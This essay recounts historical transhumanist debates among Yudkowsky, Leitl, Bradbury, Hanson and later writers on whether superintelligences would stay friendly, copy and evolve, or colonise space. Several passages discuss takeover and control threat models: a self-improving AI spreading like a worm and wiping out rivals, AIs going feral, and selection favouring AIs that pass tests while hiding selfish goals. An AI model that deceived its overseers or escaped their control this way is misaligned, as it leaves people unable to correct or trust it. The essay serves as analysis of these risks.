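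He could have pressed this point harder. The plan works only if stable goals are possible, no hostile goal overrides them, the programmers choose the right ones, and they finish before somebody else builds something worse. Nobody is close to certain about any of these conditions. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the plan succeeds about 6% of the time.

Den Otter disputed the 0.1% chance of survival that Yudkowsky gave each upload, which assumed that a thousand people would upload and only one would survive. Den Otter expected a smaller group whose members would make a deal. Each would be able to destroy the others even after being attacked, so none would attack. If mutual deterrence could work for "tribes of highly irrational monkeys", he wrote, it should work for rational superintelligences. He put an upload's chances in the same range as the Sysop's, and said he would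 rather fight a thousand equals than one vastly superior mind.

Yudkowsky granted that such a standoff, once in place, might have a 20% to 40% chance of remaining stable, but he didn't see how anyone could reach it. The uploads would have to stay exactly equal from a basement laboratory to superintelligence, because the first to pull ahead could attack the others or write a Sysop before they did. Den Otter's own theory of motives supports this objection, since a mind that wants total control has most reason to strike when it first gains a lead. In 1999 he had conceded that each upload would sooner or later act only for itself, unless they merged. When Max More suggested that superintelligences would benefit from cooperation and exchange, den Otter couldn't imagine why they would need peers, which leaves fear as the uploads' only reason to keep their deal.

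Den Otter hoped to become a superintelligence himself and enjoy permanent bliss while mindless Sysops looked after him. Yudkowsky replied that if a Sysop that served Den Otter could be built safely, so could one that protected humanity, since whom it served made no difference to whether it worked. That is reasonable as far as stability goes, but an upload already has motives, whereas the programmers of an AI have to work out which motives to give it and how to write them down.

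Yudkowsky thought that an upload would probably lose this advantage as it grew, because human minds didn't evolve to withstand redesign. He mentioned patients with damage to the right side of the brain who can't move an arm, don't know they can't, and invent excuses for not moving it. Someone who altered his own mind might damage it in a similar way and not notice. Den Otter advised "Upload, expand, reconsider", which is prudent only if the mind that reconsiders still wants what den Otter wanted.

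## Would a superintelligence reproduce? Leitl and Yudkowsky, autumn 2000

Clemmensen in 1998 and Yudkowsky in March 2000 had argued that selection can't shape a lone superintelligence, because selection needs a population. In the autumn of 2000, Eugene Leitl argued that such a superintelligence would copy itself, that the copies would differ, and that selection would start again among its descendants.

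He made this case in an Extropians thread, *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, which ran from 5 September into October. Early on, a subscriber using the name Zero Powers said that in the AI's place he would feel exploited by humans asking for help with their "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky replied that an evolved human would feel that way, but that this was no evidence of how an AI would feel. Several subscribers then offered reasons for hope, and Yudkowsky and Leitl clashed over reproduction three weeks later.

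### Gratitude and trade

Michael Lorrey thought that an AI built by humans was a product of millions of years of evolution. He expected it to grasp soon that it owed its existence to its makers and that, like an adolescent, it still needed their help to become independent. It would learn how markets worked and solve people's problems in exchange for more computing power and more freedom. Oversight systems would shut down any AI that turned out to be a psychopath.

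Yudkowsky answered that although evolution had shaped the AI's makers, it did not follow that the AI would behave like them. He added that an AI would work for its independence only if it wanted independence, and that Lorrey had tacitly assumed this desire without explaining where it would come from.

Lorrey then offered a better version of the argument. Programmers hate to write from scratch what already exists, so he expected the first superintelligence to borrow heavily from the human mind. Everything it knew at first would also come from human civilisation, which would make it humanlike until its knowledge outgrew ours. He expected it to be curious, as apes and dolphins are, and so to want to get out of the "jar" it grew up in. Yudkowsky pointed out that apes and dolphins, like humans, were products of evolution. He said that he also borrowed from the human mind, but not blindly, and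 that its self-favouring parts weren't hard to spot.

Lorrey's point about borrowing has aged better than the rest of his argument. Today's language models learn from human writing, which gives them a source of humanlike behaviour that a hand-written AI would lack. It is much less clear that they would learn gratitude in particular, since people also write a lot about betrayal and hard bargaining.

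### Breeding for friendliness

J. R. Molloy wanted to use genetic programming, in which programmers test many programs, delete the worst and replace them with altered copies of the best. Under his plan, developers would make millions of copies of the first AI and have them compete to reproduce. They would breed the friendliest and terminate the rest. He thought that by the time the AIs surpassed humans, generations of culling would have made them more trustworthy than any person.

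Leitl agreed with Molloy about the method. He thought evolution was by far the simplest way to a robust AI, and that programmers would never write a superintelligence by hand. But he argued in his reply that culling wouldn't keep it friendly, and asked whether Molloy had never been bitten by a dog. One of his reasons was undecidability, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some particular thing. An AI could therefore pass its tests with a dangerous trait that had not yet shown itself. A harmless AI could also have descendants that mutated. Because AIs would be so useful, people would run many of them for a long time, and rare failures would eventually happen.

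The undecidability result is weaker than it sounds, because it covers all possible programs, and engineers can restrict themselves to ones they know how to check. Programs that had bred themselves, as Molloy proposed, would be hard to check. His main problem, though, was that a breeder selects for what he can see. For centuries, farmers weeding rice fields by hand pulled up the barnyard grass they recognised, and so unintentionally bred some that looks too much like young rice to pick out easily. Molloy would also have to decide what he was breeding for. When another subscriber, Andrew Lias, asked what "friendly" meant, Molloy answered that everyone probably had their own idea.

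### What humans could offer

Leitl's account of friendliness came from game theory. Selfish agents cooperate if they deal with each other repeatedly, can recognise each other, and both gain. A baker deals honestly with customers who will return, who remember him, and whose money he wants. AIs might meet these conditions among themselves. He thought humans would fail the last condition, because a superintelligence would get nothing measurable from dealing with us, just as we get nothing from an ant colony under a tree three streets away. In October Leitl told Barbara Lamar, who had asked about research on evolving cooperative programs, that an AI could gain nothing from a human except the atoms in the human's body.

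Economists' standard reply is that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still employs one, because an hour of typing is an hour away from surgery. But the surgeon can't turn the secretary into a second surgeon. If a superintelligence could use the matter and energy that keep a person alive to build something more productive, it would gain more by doing that than by trading. Leitl thought it could, because he considered humans extremely wasteful of time, space and energy compared with machines assembled atom by atom.

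Leitl's conditions apply only to agents that help others for profit. Someone who feeds the birds in her garden does it because she likes birds, and she gets nothing back that Leitl would count as profit. An AI could treat us the same way if it had a similar desire.

Jon Reeves, who had been reading the thread in silence, asked why an AI would want to be *un*friendly. He said that exterminating billions of people would take a lot of effort and that most thinking beings value diversity. Yudkowsky agreed that the AI would have no motive to exterminate anyone. He thought the danger was that it would see no particular difference between humans and other matter and would use us for spare parts. He said it wouldn't value diversity either, unless something had put that goal into its code. Friendliness, he said, could be there simply "because the programming team put it there".

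This is a fair demand to make of anyone who predicts what an AI will want, and Lorrey had no good answer to it. But goals don't have to come from programmers. Natural selection gave humans theirs without anyone intending it, and Leitl thought it would do the same for the descendants of Yudkowsky's AI.

### "Only then it radiates"

On 27 September Leitl told Molloy that breeding from the friendliest AIs was irrelevant, because the first AI to enter a loop of self-improvement would wipe out all the others. "Only then it radiates," he added. In biology, a lineage radiates when it splits into many different kinds. The finches of the Galápagos, for example, descend from one ancestral species and now form more than a dozen, with beaks suited to different foods.

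A year earlier Leitl had pictured a long upheaval with many parties. Yudkowsky, who had always expected one fast winner, remarked a little sourly that Leitl used to pour "buckets of objections" on the idea. He then asked why the winner would radiate, or split into diverging kinds, and considered its possible supergoals: to be friendly, to survive, to be happy, or to maximise some quantity inside its own program or out in the universe. He saw no reason in any of these for it to split. He concluded that it would do so only if it had an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at the expense of its own welfare.

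He was right about the goals on his list. An AI that wants to prove theorems may well want more computers and more copies of itself to run on them. But it would want those copies to prove theorems too, since a copy that preferred to do something else would waste hardware.

Leitl replied on 2 October that radiation needs no goal, because it emerges as soon as things have to copy themselves imperfectly with limited resources. He had already described how this might start. The first AI on the network spreads altered copies of itself like a computer worm. Copying is much faster than building new computers, even with nanotechnology, so the copies soon run out of room. They then have to compete, and the less fit are deleted.

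Yudkowsky was talking about a motive, while Leitl was talking about a process that doesn't require one. When a hospital relies heavily on one antibiotic, resistant bacteria become common there, although no bacterium wants to be resistant and the staff want to prevent resistance. So even a complete list of the winner's possible goals can't refute Leitl. But the process needs certain conditions, and a mind that understands them might prevent them. Leitl assumed that the copying would be imperfect, and this depends partly on how carefully the superintelligence does it.

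Yudkowsky had already addressed the process on 28 September, in a reply to the Australian writer Damien Broderick. Broderick suspected him of assuming that superintelligences would never copy themselves, or would check the copies perfectly forever. Yudkowsky said that both sounded much more plausible than the alternatives, since perfect error-checking didn't look difficult for a superintelligence willing to use the computing power. He said that only "a stupid SI" would let its copies diverge by accident, because a superintelligence could foresee and prevent anything that humans can foresee.

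### A copying advantage of 1 percent

Suppose that a network is full, so that a program can be copied only when another is deleted. One program in a million has a small change that lets it leave 1% more copies per generation than the rest. The ratio of variants to originals then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, and the two kinds are equally common after *n* generations, where

1.01ⁿ = 1,000,000, so *n* = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390.

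After another 1,390 generations, the originals are down to about one in a million. If a generation lasts a day, the variants catch up in less than four years. With the microsecond generations Leitl imagined in 1998, they catch up in about 1.4 milliseconds.

The arithmetic works only if the variant's descendants inherit its advantage. If the variant copied itself faster because it ran on a better computer, its copies elsewhere would lose the advantage and the ratio would stop growing.

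The variant also has to arise, and engineers can make that extremely unlikely. A checksum, a short number calculated from a whole file, shows whether a copy matches the original. A good 256-bit checksum takes up only 32 bytes and would miss a random error about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. A commenter in the online discussion *intelligence or evolution* argues that if preventing every future mutation took 0.001% of a superintelligence's resources, it need never lose more than that to mutations. Yudkowsky's confidence looks justified for exact copies of a fixed program.

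But a self-improving mind is supposed to rewrite its own code, and a checksum can't distinguish an improvement from a mistake. On 25 September Leitl (2000) had warned that if an AI kept rewriting pieces of itself, Darwin would want to come in "through every back door". Copies working in different places will also learn different things. The forum post *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* argues that a fully autonomous AI constantly exchanges inputs and outputs with a noisy world, so nobody can determine in advance how its code will function there.

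Some variation therefore seems hard to avoid. But variation leads to selection only if it affects how often each copy is copied, and a mind that centrally decides what runs where could prevent that. Yudkowsky expected the parts of a superintelligence to share their goals and algorithms, so that they would disagree only about "the third decimal place" and could compromise or flip a coin. He compared the result to a multicellular organism that could not get cancer. Carl Shulman later suggested a similar arrangement for uploads, in which copies of one trusted person consent to be deleted after a limited time, before their values can drift.

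### Cancer and monoculture

Excluding cancer is a large assumption, because some cells in a body grow out of control even though they all have nearly identical genes and strong defences against runaway growth. Leitl had raised this sort of danger in late 1998, when he argued that a civilisation of identical minds would be unstable because one part might "grow frisky" and spread through the rest like a brush fire.

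Yudkowsky had answered that the complexity of harmful programs arising by chance grows only with the logarithm of computing power. A particular string of 100 bits turns up by chance about once in 10³⁰ tries. Doubling the number of tries adds only one bit to the length of string one can expect to find, so defences would only have to improve slowly.

That is correct for a program that has to arise from nothing. A cancer cell, however, inherits everything it needs to divide and only loses the controls that stop it. Likewise, a superintelligence that can copy itself already has working machinery for copying, so an error would only have to disable the limits on copying. The designer's remedy is to have several independent limits. If each of three fails once in a billion copies, all three fail together once in 10²⁷. But identical minds could share a flaw that breaks all three at once, so Leitl's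 worry about monoculture is harder to dismiss than his worry about random errors.

### Corporations and nanodevices

The argument continued on SL4 in January 2004, when Perry Metzger, who had started the Extropians list, wrote that getting rid of selection pressure was like trying to get rid of gravitation, so long as competitors with limited resources passed on their traits. Yudkowsky objected that noticeable selection also requires frequent deaths, substantial variation and many generations. Metzger answered that slight advantages compound. He added that Russian breeders had made astounding changes in wild animals within a dozen generations, and that companies and investment strategies evolve without genes.

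Yudkowsky quoted Metzger at the head of a longer reply, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007). He complained that "you have selection pressure" doesn't say how much, and turned to Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic).

The covariance is large only if individuals differ in both the characteristic and the number of offspring they leave, and the two differences go together. In the copying example, the variants' share rises by about one part in a hundred million in the first generation, when nearly all the programs are alike, and by about a quarter of a percentage point per generation when the two kinds are equally common. Yudkowsky added that evolution can build complex adaptations only if offspring also inherit characteristics very accurately over many generations and new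 individuals often replace a large part of the population.

Corporations compete, die and sometimes spin off new companies. But much of a company's character comes from its leading executives, who can't be duplicated, so a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. If the resemblance disappears after four generations, selection can accumulate over four generations at most. Yudkowsky attributes most of a company's complicated features to the people who designed them. A reader objected in the comments that a firm's successful idea can spread to other firms without any company reproducing. This is closer to what Metzger had meant, and it would mean looking for evolution among business practices instead of companies.

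Nanodevices could copy themselves far more accurately. Yudkowsky followed a proposal from the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology and guidelines for its safe use, and suggested encrypting the devices' instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. Almost no mutant would then work. Some assembly errors might still pass from one device to the next, but he expected them to have very little effect on copying speed.

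The devices would also run out of material. If each contains a billion atoms, a single device needs about 136 doublings to use up the Earth. Over 136 generations, a variant with a 1% advantage goes from one in a million to about four in a million. After that, new devices can be built only if old ones are destroyed. Yudkowsky thought less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died.

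Another commenter accepted these conditions for the evolution of complex structures but pointed out that dangerous changes can be simple. If each device contains a circuit that stops it from copying itself, and a mutation breaks that circuit in one device, its descendants could multiply without limit after a single step of selection. This objection supports part of Leitl's case, since a kind that copies more can take over without evolving anything new. The rest of his case depends on the longer evolution of complex structures, because he expected evolutionary radiation to produce creatures of every sort, some of them "dumb as dirt", that would fill every available niche.

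### Domesticated and feral AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, revived the argument from selection in 2023. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the difference. He argued that AI development in a competitive economy meets all three, and that selection would therefore make AI systems selfish and power-seeking.

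The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dog breeding also meets the three conditions and has produced many meek and obedient dogs. What selection favours depends on who controls reproduction. They call AI "domesticated" as long as humans decide which systems to develop, copy and release, and observe that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow improvements from one another's systems. An AI that redesigned itself with foresight would not be evolving blindly either. Yudkowsky made much the same point to Leitl in September 2000, when he described evolution as intelligent design with the intelligence set to zero.

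Boudry and Friederich's argument makes Molloy's plan look less foolish than Leitl thought, but it doesn't make the plan safe. They acknowledge that an army could breed domesticated AIs to kill. They also consider an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders, and object that such an AI must already be selfish, so the deception can't explain how it became selfish. That answer doesn't cover cases like barnyard grass, where deception evolved without any intent to deceive. Selection could likewise favour AIs that behave well in tests for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Boudry and Friederich think designers would probably notice if selfishness built up over many generations, and they have seen no compelling reason to expect otherwise. That depends on how well designers can see inside the systems they select.

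They agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. They consider such AIs, which are close to the worm Leitl described in 2000, a grave danger.

Keeping AI domesticated everywhere requires somebody with the power to prevent exceptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that controlling our own evolution would take a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. The Sysop would be a singleton. Leitl thought that anything able to suspend natural selection would have to know everything, be everywhere and be able to do anything. He thought a less powerful being might manage it in a small region, but only until a more powerful one arrived.

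His best reason for doubting that the pocket could grow was distance. A Sysop that stays in one place can respond to events only as fast as light brings news of them, which limits the region it can control. To control more, it has to send a copy of itself far away, creating a population of superintelligences that must each stay faithful to the original design for years without consulting the others. Yudkowsky expected their identical goals to keep them united. If he was wrong, the Sysop would have to stay in one place and leave the rest of the galaxy to whatever was willing to spread.

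## Would superintelligences expand into space? Hanson, Bradbury and Leitl, 1998 to 2001

In July 1998, Hanson told Clemmensen that selection and legacy both favour a wish to spread through space. He had just finished a paper on the subject, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), in which he used economics to predict how settlers would behave at the edge of an expanding civilisation, without first asking what they valued. Carl Feynman had suggested the basic idea, and Leitl, Finney, Metzger and Sullivan commented on drafts.

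Robert Bradbury thought that superintelligences would see no reason to expand into the rest of the galaxy. He argued this on the Extropians list for years, mostly against Leitl, who thought that a single superintelligence that did expand would be enough to fill the galaxy.

### Seeds, oases and the frontier

Hanson pictures space as nearly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A seed, which might be a small robotic probe, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony that later launches seeds of its own. Many break down on the way or hit dust, but a survivor that finds an unoccupied oasis starts the cycle again.

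If a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the trip, then each colony produces on average

G = N / A

new colonies. The speed of the advance is x/T, where x is the distance between one colony and the next and T is the time from one landing to the next, including the years spent growing. A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds, but its descendants advance more slowly.

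The table compares three policies using invented numbers. In each, the seeds travel 100 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 200 years, and one in ten arrives.

| Policy | Years spent growing | Seeds launched | New colonies per colony (G) | Speed of advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 800 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% of light speed |
| Hasty | 50 | 10 | 1 | 40% of light speed |
| Reckless | 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 45% of light speed |

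After 10,000 years the patient settlers have travelled 1,000 light years and the hasty ones 4,000. The reckless ones lead at first, but their numbers halve with every hop, so only about a thousandth of them are left after ten hops. In the long run, therefore, everyone at the edge is hasty, whether they left early because they love exploring or because they disliked their neighbours.

Hanson's general rule is that colonists at a stable edge move at the highest speed x/T for which G is at least 1. If G were higher than 1 there, some colonists could leave a little sooner, launch fewer seeds, still replace themselves and get ahead of the others. So on average, one seed from each oasis at the edge survives to found a colony, however many the oasis launches.

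Such waste makes tough seeds very valuable. If every light year is equally dangerous, doubling a seed's toughness could raise its survival rate from one in a trillion to one in a million, so a million tougher seeds would yield as many survivors as a trillion ordinary ones.

This result assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that colonists' values differ or can change, and that each colony is free to act on its own. It also assumes that separate civilisations start far enough apart for selection to take effect before they meet, that technology has stopped improving, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before landing there, so the first arrival gets it. Hanson says other assumptions would also be reasonable, and he lists things he left out, including agreements between colonies and slower waves of settlers who want something else. A second wave at 79% of the first one's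 speed would still reach about half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

### Bradbury's reasons for staying at home

Some astronomers had already argued that advanced civilisations would not expand. Hanson quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who reasoned that aggressive societies destroy themselves soon after they invent sufficiently terrible weapons, so the societies that last long enough to settle the galaxy are the least likely to conquer it. This is also a selection argument, but it reaches the opposite conclusion.

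Bradbury argued from the physics of computers instead. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1997) describes a hypothetical machine, the Matrioshka brain or M-Brain, made of shells of computers around a star, one inside another like Russian dolls. The paper is a set of working notes, and Bradbury told readers to believe it only if they could convince themselves it was accurate. In a message of November 1999, he explained that the innermost shell runs as hot as its materials allow. Each shell beyond it runs cooler, on the waste heat of the one inside it, until the outermost is almost as cold as empty space. The whole machine is several times the size of the Solar System.

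Adding another shell outside the outermost one wouldn't help, because a computer has to shed its heat into something colder and nothing colder is available. If the extra computers had their own fusion reactors, they would have to radiate the reactors' heat as well as the heat from the inner shells. Colder radiators also have to be much bigger, since halving the temperature multiplies the necessary area by 16. Bradbury therefore expected an M-Brain to run short of building material before it ran short of energy.

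Distance is the other limit. He wrote that if somebody moved your neurons a kilometre apart without speeding up the signals between them, you would think more slowly, if at all. Light takes more than eight hours to cross the orbit of Neptune, and years to reach another star. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* applies the same point to uploads that run a million times faster than a brain. A signal goes round the Earth in 2/15 of a second, which would feel like a day and a half to them. They would wait more than eight million subjective years for an answer from the nearest star.

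Bradbury concluded that a mind can't make itself cleverer by spreading out, and that colonists would cut themselves off from everything happening at home. In July 2000, he compared them to hermits who live quietly in the forest and don't build megacities there, because other people have already done that and are far ahead. He also didn't think a superintelligence needed offspring. He said in December 1999 that reproduction is nature's way of producing variants to be tested, and that a mind that can run the tests in simulation might have no use for it.

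Hanson questioned this in September 1999. He said creatures may value computing as a means to other things, and some problems might be so hard that the quickest way to solve them would be to send out probes and turn the universe into computers. Bradbury answered that few problems divide into parts that need so little communication. Hanson wanted to see an analysis before he believed this, and Bradbury admitted it was "just my gut feeling".

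Some problems can clearly be divided among M-Brains. If a thousand of them try different keys to a code, only the one that finds the right key needs to send a message. The physics still supports Bradbury's argument when thinking requires constant exchange. Sandberg (1999) notes in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that such physical limits apply to intelligent beings whatever their motives.

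But Bradbury's reasons mostly explain why a colony is of no use to the mind that founds it, and a colony could grow without benefiting its founder. Many families in nineteenth-century Britain gained very little from a son who emigrated to Australia and seldom wrote, but the descendants of such sons still populated the country.

### The exchange of July 2001

On 17 July 2001, Bradbury asked the list for good reasons to colonise other stars instead of making the best use of nearby matter. He said he didn't spend his own resources planting flowers in Bali. Leitl replied that the two aren't exclusive and that one would of course do both.

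Bradbury set out his argument the next morning. In his account, natural selection works on simple life through the hazards of planets and galaxies. A technological species passes quickly through the Singularity, and its growth levels off once it has arranged all the local matter as well as physics allows. By then it has removed nearly every hazard, so natural selection stops and the species directs its own evolution. To avoid wasting scarce matter on known failures, it wants to know which designs others have already tried. Two M-Brains on opposite sides of an expanding frontier might try the same design at the same moment, and neither could warn the other in time. Conscious beings also realise that however fast they spread, the stars will run out one day. Bradbury thought they would all conclude that expansion is pointless, and he accused Leitl of combining "post-singularity technologies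 with pre-singularity personal motivational systems".

Leitl answered less than three hours later. He said that planet-sized and star-sized brains are not single minds but populations, "very diverse ecologies", and asked whether every member would abstain from expanding. He thought running out of stars would be a reason for a gold rush. He also didn't think a civilisation needed to pass through the Singularity before expanding, since humans might send a slow mission to another star within a few decades. If the superintelligences stayed at home, he argued, humans could have the rest of the galaxy.

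Bradbury's charge applies to some of what Leitl wrote. Leitl said that he didn't find expansion pointless and knew a great many people who agreed, which is poor evidence about a Matrioshka brain. But his main argument, as in 2000, was about selection rather than motives, and this time the pioneers didn't need to be conscious. He expected the frontier to select for speed and numerous offspring, and probably against sentience, because a stripped-down seed needs fewer atoms and less time to grow. "Pioneers are not philosophers," he wrote. If the pioneers aren't conscious, a conclusion that all conscious beings would reach doesn't tell us what they will do.

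They also had different parts of natural selection in mind. Bradbury's M-Brains remove the hazards that kill creatures. But selection can also work through differences in reproduction, so an M-Brain that lives until its protons decay can still be outnumbered a billion to one by something that copies itself.

Bradbury took the levelling off at the top of the curve to be the point where selection ends, but in Hanson's model it is about when colonists should set out. While wealth at home is growing fast, even a colonist who cares only about spreading does better to stay and invest, because he can launch far more seeds later. Under the conditions Hanson considers most closely, colonists should leave only after growth at home begins to slow.

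### Ten thousand minds

Leitl compared Bradbury's prediction to all the air in a room gathering in one corner by chance and leaving him to suffocate. Suppose there are 10,000 independent minds and each has only one chance in a thousand of ever deciding to expand. The chance that none of them does is

0.999¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 22,000. For even odds that all of them stay at home, each one's chance of expanding would have to be about 0.00007. Time makes things worse. If a single mind has one chance in a million per century of changing its policy, the chance that it stays put for a billion years is also about 0.00005.

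So Bradbury has to deny that the minds are independent, which isn't absurd. If 10,000 pocket calculators all give 56 for 7 × 8, their agreement isn't a coincidence, because they are all working out the same answer. If there is an even chance that some argument against expansion convinces every sufficiently intelligent mind, there is at least an even chance that none of the 10,000 minds expands into space.

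Bradbury had given his reasons for expecting agreement in the November 1999 message, a reply to a subscriber named Billy Brown. He thought humans differ so much because they exchange information so slowly. Married people are said to grow more alike, and he expected minds with far faster links to end up sharing nearly everything they know. Their remaining differences would be little more than "fashion statements". He also expected physical limits to push all superintelligences towards a small number of best designs.

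The first reason is plausible inside one M-Brain, but it fails between stars because of the same delays that Bradbury used to argue that colonies are useless. In the same message, he warned that a distant mind able to modify itself might well decide that its interests differed from those of its makers. The second reason concerns designs, and similar designs can serve different purposes. Airliners look much alike because the same aerodynamics apply to all of them, but they fly to different destinations. A mind that wants to plant as many gardens as possible would find other stars useful even if it accepted everything Bradbury said about computing.

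He thought that superintelligences would all adopt one of two aims, to last as long as the universe allows or to escape from it, because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. But physics only determines which aims are achievable. He would need a further argument to show that every mind would want one of these two.

The minds might also stay at home because someone forces them to. Leitl allowed for this when he told Bradbury that he would expand "unless you'll stop me". But Leitl had already doubted that a Sysop could police distant stars, and Bradbury doubted that anyone could enforce instructions across galactic distances. Brown had suggested that a probe might weigh only a few grams, which would make it easy to miss.

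Two years before this exchange, Bradbury had used much the same argument as Leitl. In July 1999 Michael Lorrey suggested that a society might settle nearby stars without ever needing computers much more intelligent than people. Bradbury (1999), in *SETSIs*, agreed that this could happen but replied that it didn't show *all* civilisations would stop there. He expected "ruthlessly efficient" natural selection, in which those who accepted the offer to become M-Brains would outlive those who declined, because only M-Brains could prevent a galactic catastrophe.

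The argument continued into the summer of 2003. In July, Hanson (2003) said that Bradbury had projected his own desires onto advanced life, and that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe. In August, Lee Corbin repeated that "it only takes one", and BillK objected that biologists distinguish two reproductive strategies. Some species, such as mice, have many young and neglect them, while others, such as elephants, have few and look after them well. Elephants show that the fastest breeders don't always win, but slow breeding does best in crowded habitats, and the frontier of a nearly empty galaxy is not crowded.

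### The empty sky as evidence

Both sides appealed to the Fermi paradox. The universe is old enough for somebody to have crossed the galaxy many times over, yet we see no sign of anyone. The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have raised this puzzle over lunch in 1950.

Leitl thought that we could not exist if we had advanced neighbours, because they would already have used the Solar System for something else. He inferred that intelligent life is extremely rare. In April 2000, Bradbury gave three possible reasons why nobody had colonised the whole galaxy: intelligent technological life might be very difficult to produce, its members might value diversity or have moral objections, or widely scattered computers might bring too little benefit. He favoured a different explanation from Leitl's, writing that July that he was "pretty sure" the reason was that costs exceeded benefits.

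Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, pointed out in July 2001 that Leitl's conclusion followed only if all advanced species were Darwinian and expansive, which was an assumption. Leitl replied that his argument was statistical, since only expansive cultures multiply enough to become visible across astronomical distances. Yudkowsky added that the paradox arises if even one species close enough for its light to have reached us was either Darwinian or Friendly, his word for benevolent by design. A Friendly species would presumably have come to help. He thought that any solution implied something really strange.

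A little mathematics shows why the silence can't settle the dispute. If N is the expected number of civilisations that could have reached us by now, and p is the chance that any one of them expands, then under simple assumptions the probability of an empty sky is

e^(−Np).

Suppose Bradbury is right and the galaxy has 10,000 advanced civilisations, each with one chance in 100,000 of expanding. Then Np, the expected number that expand, is 0.1, and the probability of silence is about 90%. If Leitl is right instead and every civilisation expands, but the expected number of civilisations is only 0.1, Np and the probability of silence are the same. The observed silence therefore limits Np, but we can't use it to work out N and p separately.

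Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* draws a similarly cautious conclusion from the silence. The standard stories of biologists, astronomers, physicists and social scientists together predict much more activity in the sky than we see, so at least one of the stories is wrong. Evidence about N would help more than further observations of the silence. If astronomers found life on many planets, Leitl's explanation would become harder to maintain, but Bradbury's wouldn't be the only one left, because civilisations might usually destroy themselves before they can expand.

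*Burning the Cosmic Commons* adds the possibility that colonists passed through here long ago. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Anyone left behind would be too busy catching up with the frontier to build great engineering works. That might explain why a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found none with 1% or more of its light blocked by surrounding matter. When Leitl asked in March 1998 where the artefacts were, Hanson answered that the colonists might not have stayed long enough to build visible ones.

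This version can at least be tested. Hanson predicted that astronomers would find a wall of fresh colonisation at some distance, a local shortage of the resources that support the fastest growth, and perhaps rubbish where those resources used to be. Nobody has found any of these.

Bradbury also questioned whether the sky was empty. About 90% of the galaxy's mass was invisible, and he suggested in 1999 that some of it might be cold, dark M-Brains. Later measurements of the early universe showed that ordinary matter, the kind made of atoms, is only about a sixth of all matter, so M-Brains can't account for most of the missing mass.

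### Later versions of the dispute

In 2006 Bradbury and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued in a paper that superintelligences would travel after all. They assumed that advanced civilisations care most about processing information, and so would drift towards the outer parts of the galaxy, where it is colder and computers shed heat more efficiently. They advised astronomers to search there. These civilisations would move without filling the space they crossed, so Leitl could still have asked whether every member of every one of them would show the same restraint.

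An essay at Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, defends that restraint by arguing that life fills every niche because of natural selection, not because of anything inherent in life or intelligence. Advanced beings might change mainly by some other process, such as Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives. This is a good reason not to assume that every intelligent creature wants to spread. But Lamarckian inheritance only changes where new traits come from. If one lineage acquires a habit of colonising and passes it on, that lineage still becomes more common.

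Hanson retold his frontier story for general readers in 2008, in a chapter for *Year Million*, a book edited by Damien Broderick. A commenter at Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, counted seven assumptions behind the story, including the light-speed limit, the ease of defending an oasis and variety among colonisers. If each assumption independently has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is 0.78%. This is reason for caution about the details of the frontier, but it matters less for whether anybody expands. Faster-than-light travel, for example, would violate the first assumption but make colonisation easier. Someone replied in the same discussion that they doubted virtual worlds could be seductive enough to prevent all colonisation for a million years.

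Expansion also now appears to take fewer resources than Bradbury thought. In *Eternity in six hours*, published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculate that a civilisation could send self-copying probes to a vast number of other galaxies using resources that are small on an astronomical scale. The title refers to about six hours of the Sun's energy output. In a later talk, Armstrong credited Bradbury, who had died by then, with starting this kind of calculation, and said that he had used Bradbury's figures for taking planets apart, especially Mercury. When expansion takes so little, even a mild wish to go is enough, though Bradbury could still have said that a trip with no benefit isn't worth making.

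According to the aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer equivalent of hibernation, advanced civilisations have already spread through space, as Leitl expected, and are now asleep, waiting for the universe to cool further. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so a civilisation that saved its energy for the far future might do some 10³⁰ times as much computing with it. Bradbury had suggested something similar in 1999, that superintelligences might reach their local limits and then sleep until more material for computers had formed. Hanson and the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel objected in 2019 that a computer doesn't have to dump its disorder into the cold of space. It can use any matter that isn't already in its most disordered state, and waiting doesn't increase how much disorder that matter can absorb.

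In 2021, Hanson and three colleagues tried to estimate how far alien civilisations have spread and when we might meet them, given that we see none. They began by observing that humanity seems to have appeared early, since the universe is less than 14 billion years old and some stars will shine for trillions of years. They explained this by supposing that "loud" civilisations expand, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new ones from arising there, so a species like ours can appear only before they arrive. On this account, we don't see them because they expand so fast that their light reaches us only shortly before they do. The researchers estimated that loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that we might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

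The weak point is the claim that we appeared early. Long-lived stars are small and dim, and their planets may be poor places for complex life. If so, the timing of our appearance needs much less explaining. Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in 2022 and found that the results also depend on the rule used for reasoning from one's own existence, which philosophers disagree about.
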